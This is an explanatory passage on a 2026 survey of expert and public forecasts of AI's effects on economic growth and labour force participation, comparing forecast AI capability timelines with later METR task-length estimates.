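*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published by Karger and colleagues in March 2026, is the most thorough recent survey of expectations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), whose researchers took part in the study, the 560 respondents were 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, and 38 people with strong forecasting records. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

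The median respondent in every group expected big advances in AI by 2030, annual growth of 2.5%, and a fall in labour force participation no larger than population ageing alone would cause. Government and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0% in the medium run. Blockchain.News' *Economists Forecast Modest 2030–2050 GDP Gains Despite Rapid AI Progress* (2026) gives the economists' median forecast for participation as 61% in 2030 and 58% in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025.

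The respondents also gave forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports economists' median forecasts for participation in 2050 as 59.2%, 57.0% and 55.0% respectively. The workforce would therefore be about 7% smaller under rapid progress than under slow progress. Economists disagreed considerably about the rapid case, where the middle 80% of forecasts ranged from 45.5% to 61.0%. The top of that range is above the median for slow progress, so some economists expect even very capable AI to leave participation almost unchanged.

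Participation counts people who have a job or are looking for one, so it doesn't directly measure labour's share, wages or the need for human work. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, everyone keeps working while wages collapse. According to Morningstar, the survey also asked about labour's share of income. Those answers would be a closer check on a forecast of n.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, some economists who expected slow effects cite electrification, cars and personal computers, which improved productivity only decades after they came into wide use. This argument is about adoption, so faster progress in AI would not by itself refute it.

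Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 poll that asked another panel when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, said 2047. The panel also expected the best AI to complete software tasks of about 3.5 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026.

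In its November update, METR estimated that the best models have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about a working week. If the ratio between task lengths at 50% and 80% success is the same as it was for GPT-5, the models can complete tasks of about 7 hours with 80% success, twice the length the panel expected. Progress on well-defined software tasks has probably exceeded the panel's forecasts within months, so its dates for the broader milestone may also be too late. The economists answered even earlier, and any who assumed slow progress in AI, rather than slow adoption by firms, would have reason to revise their answers.
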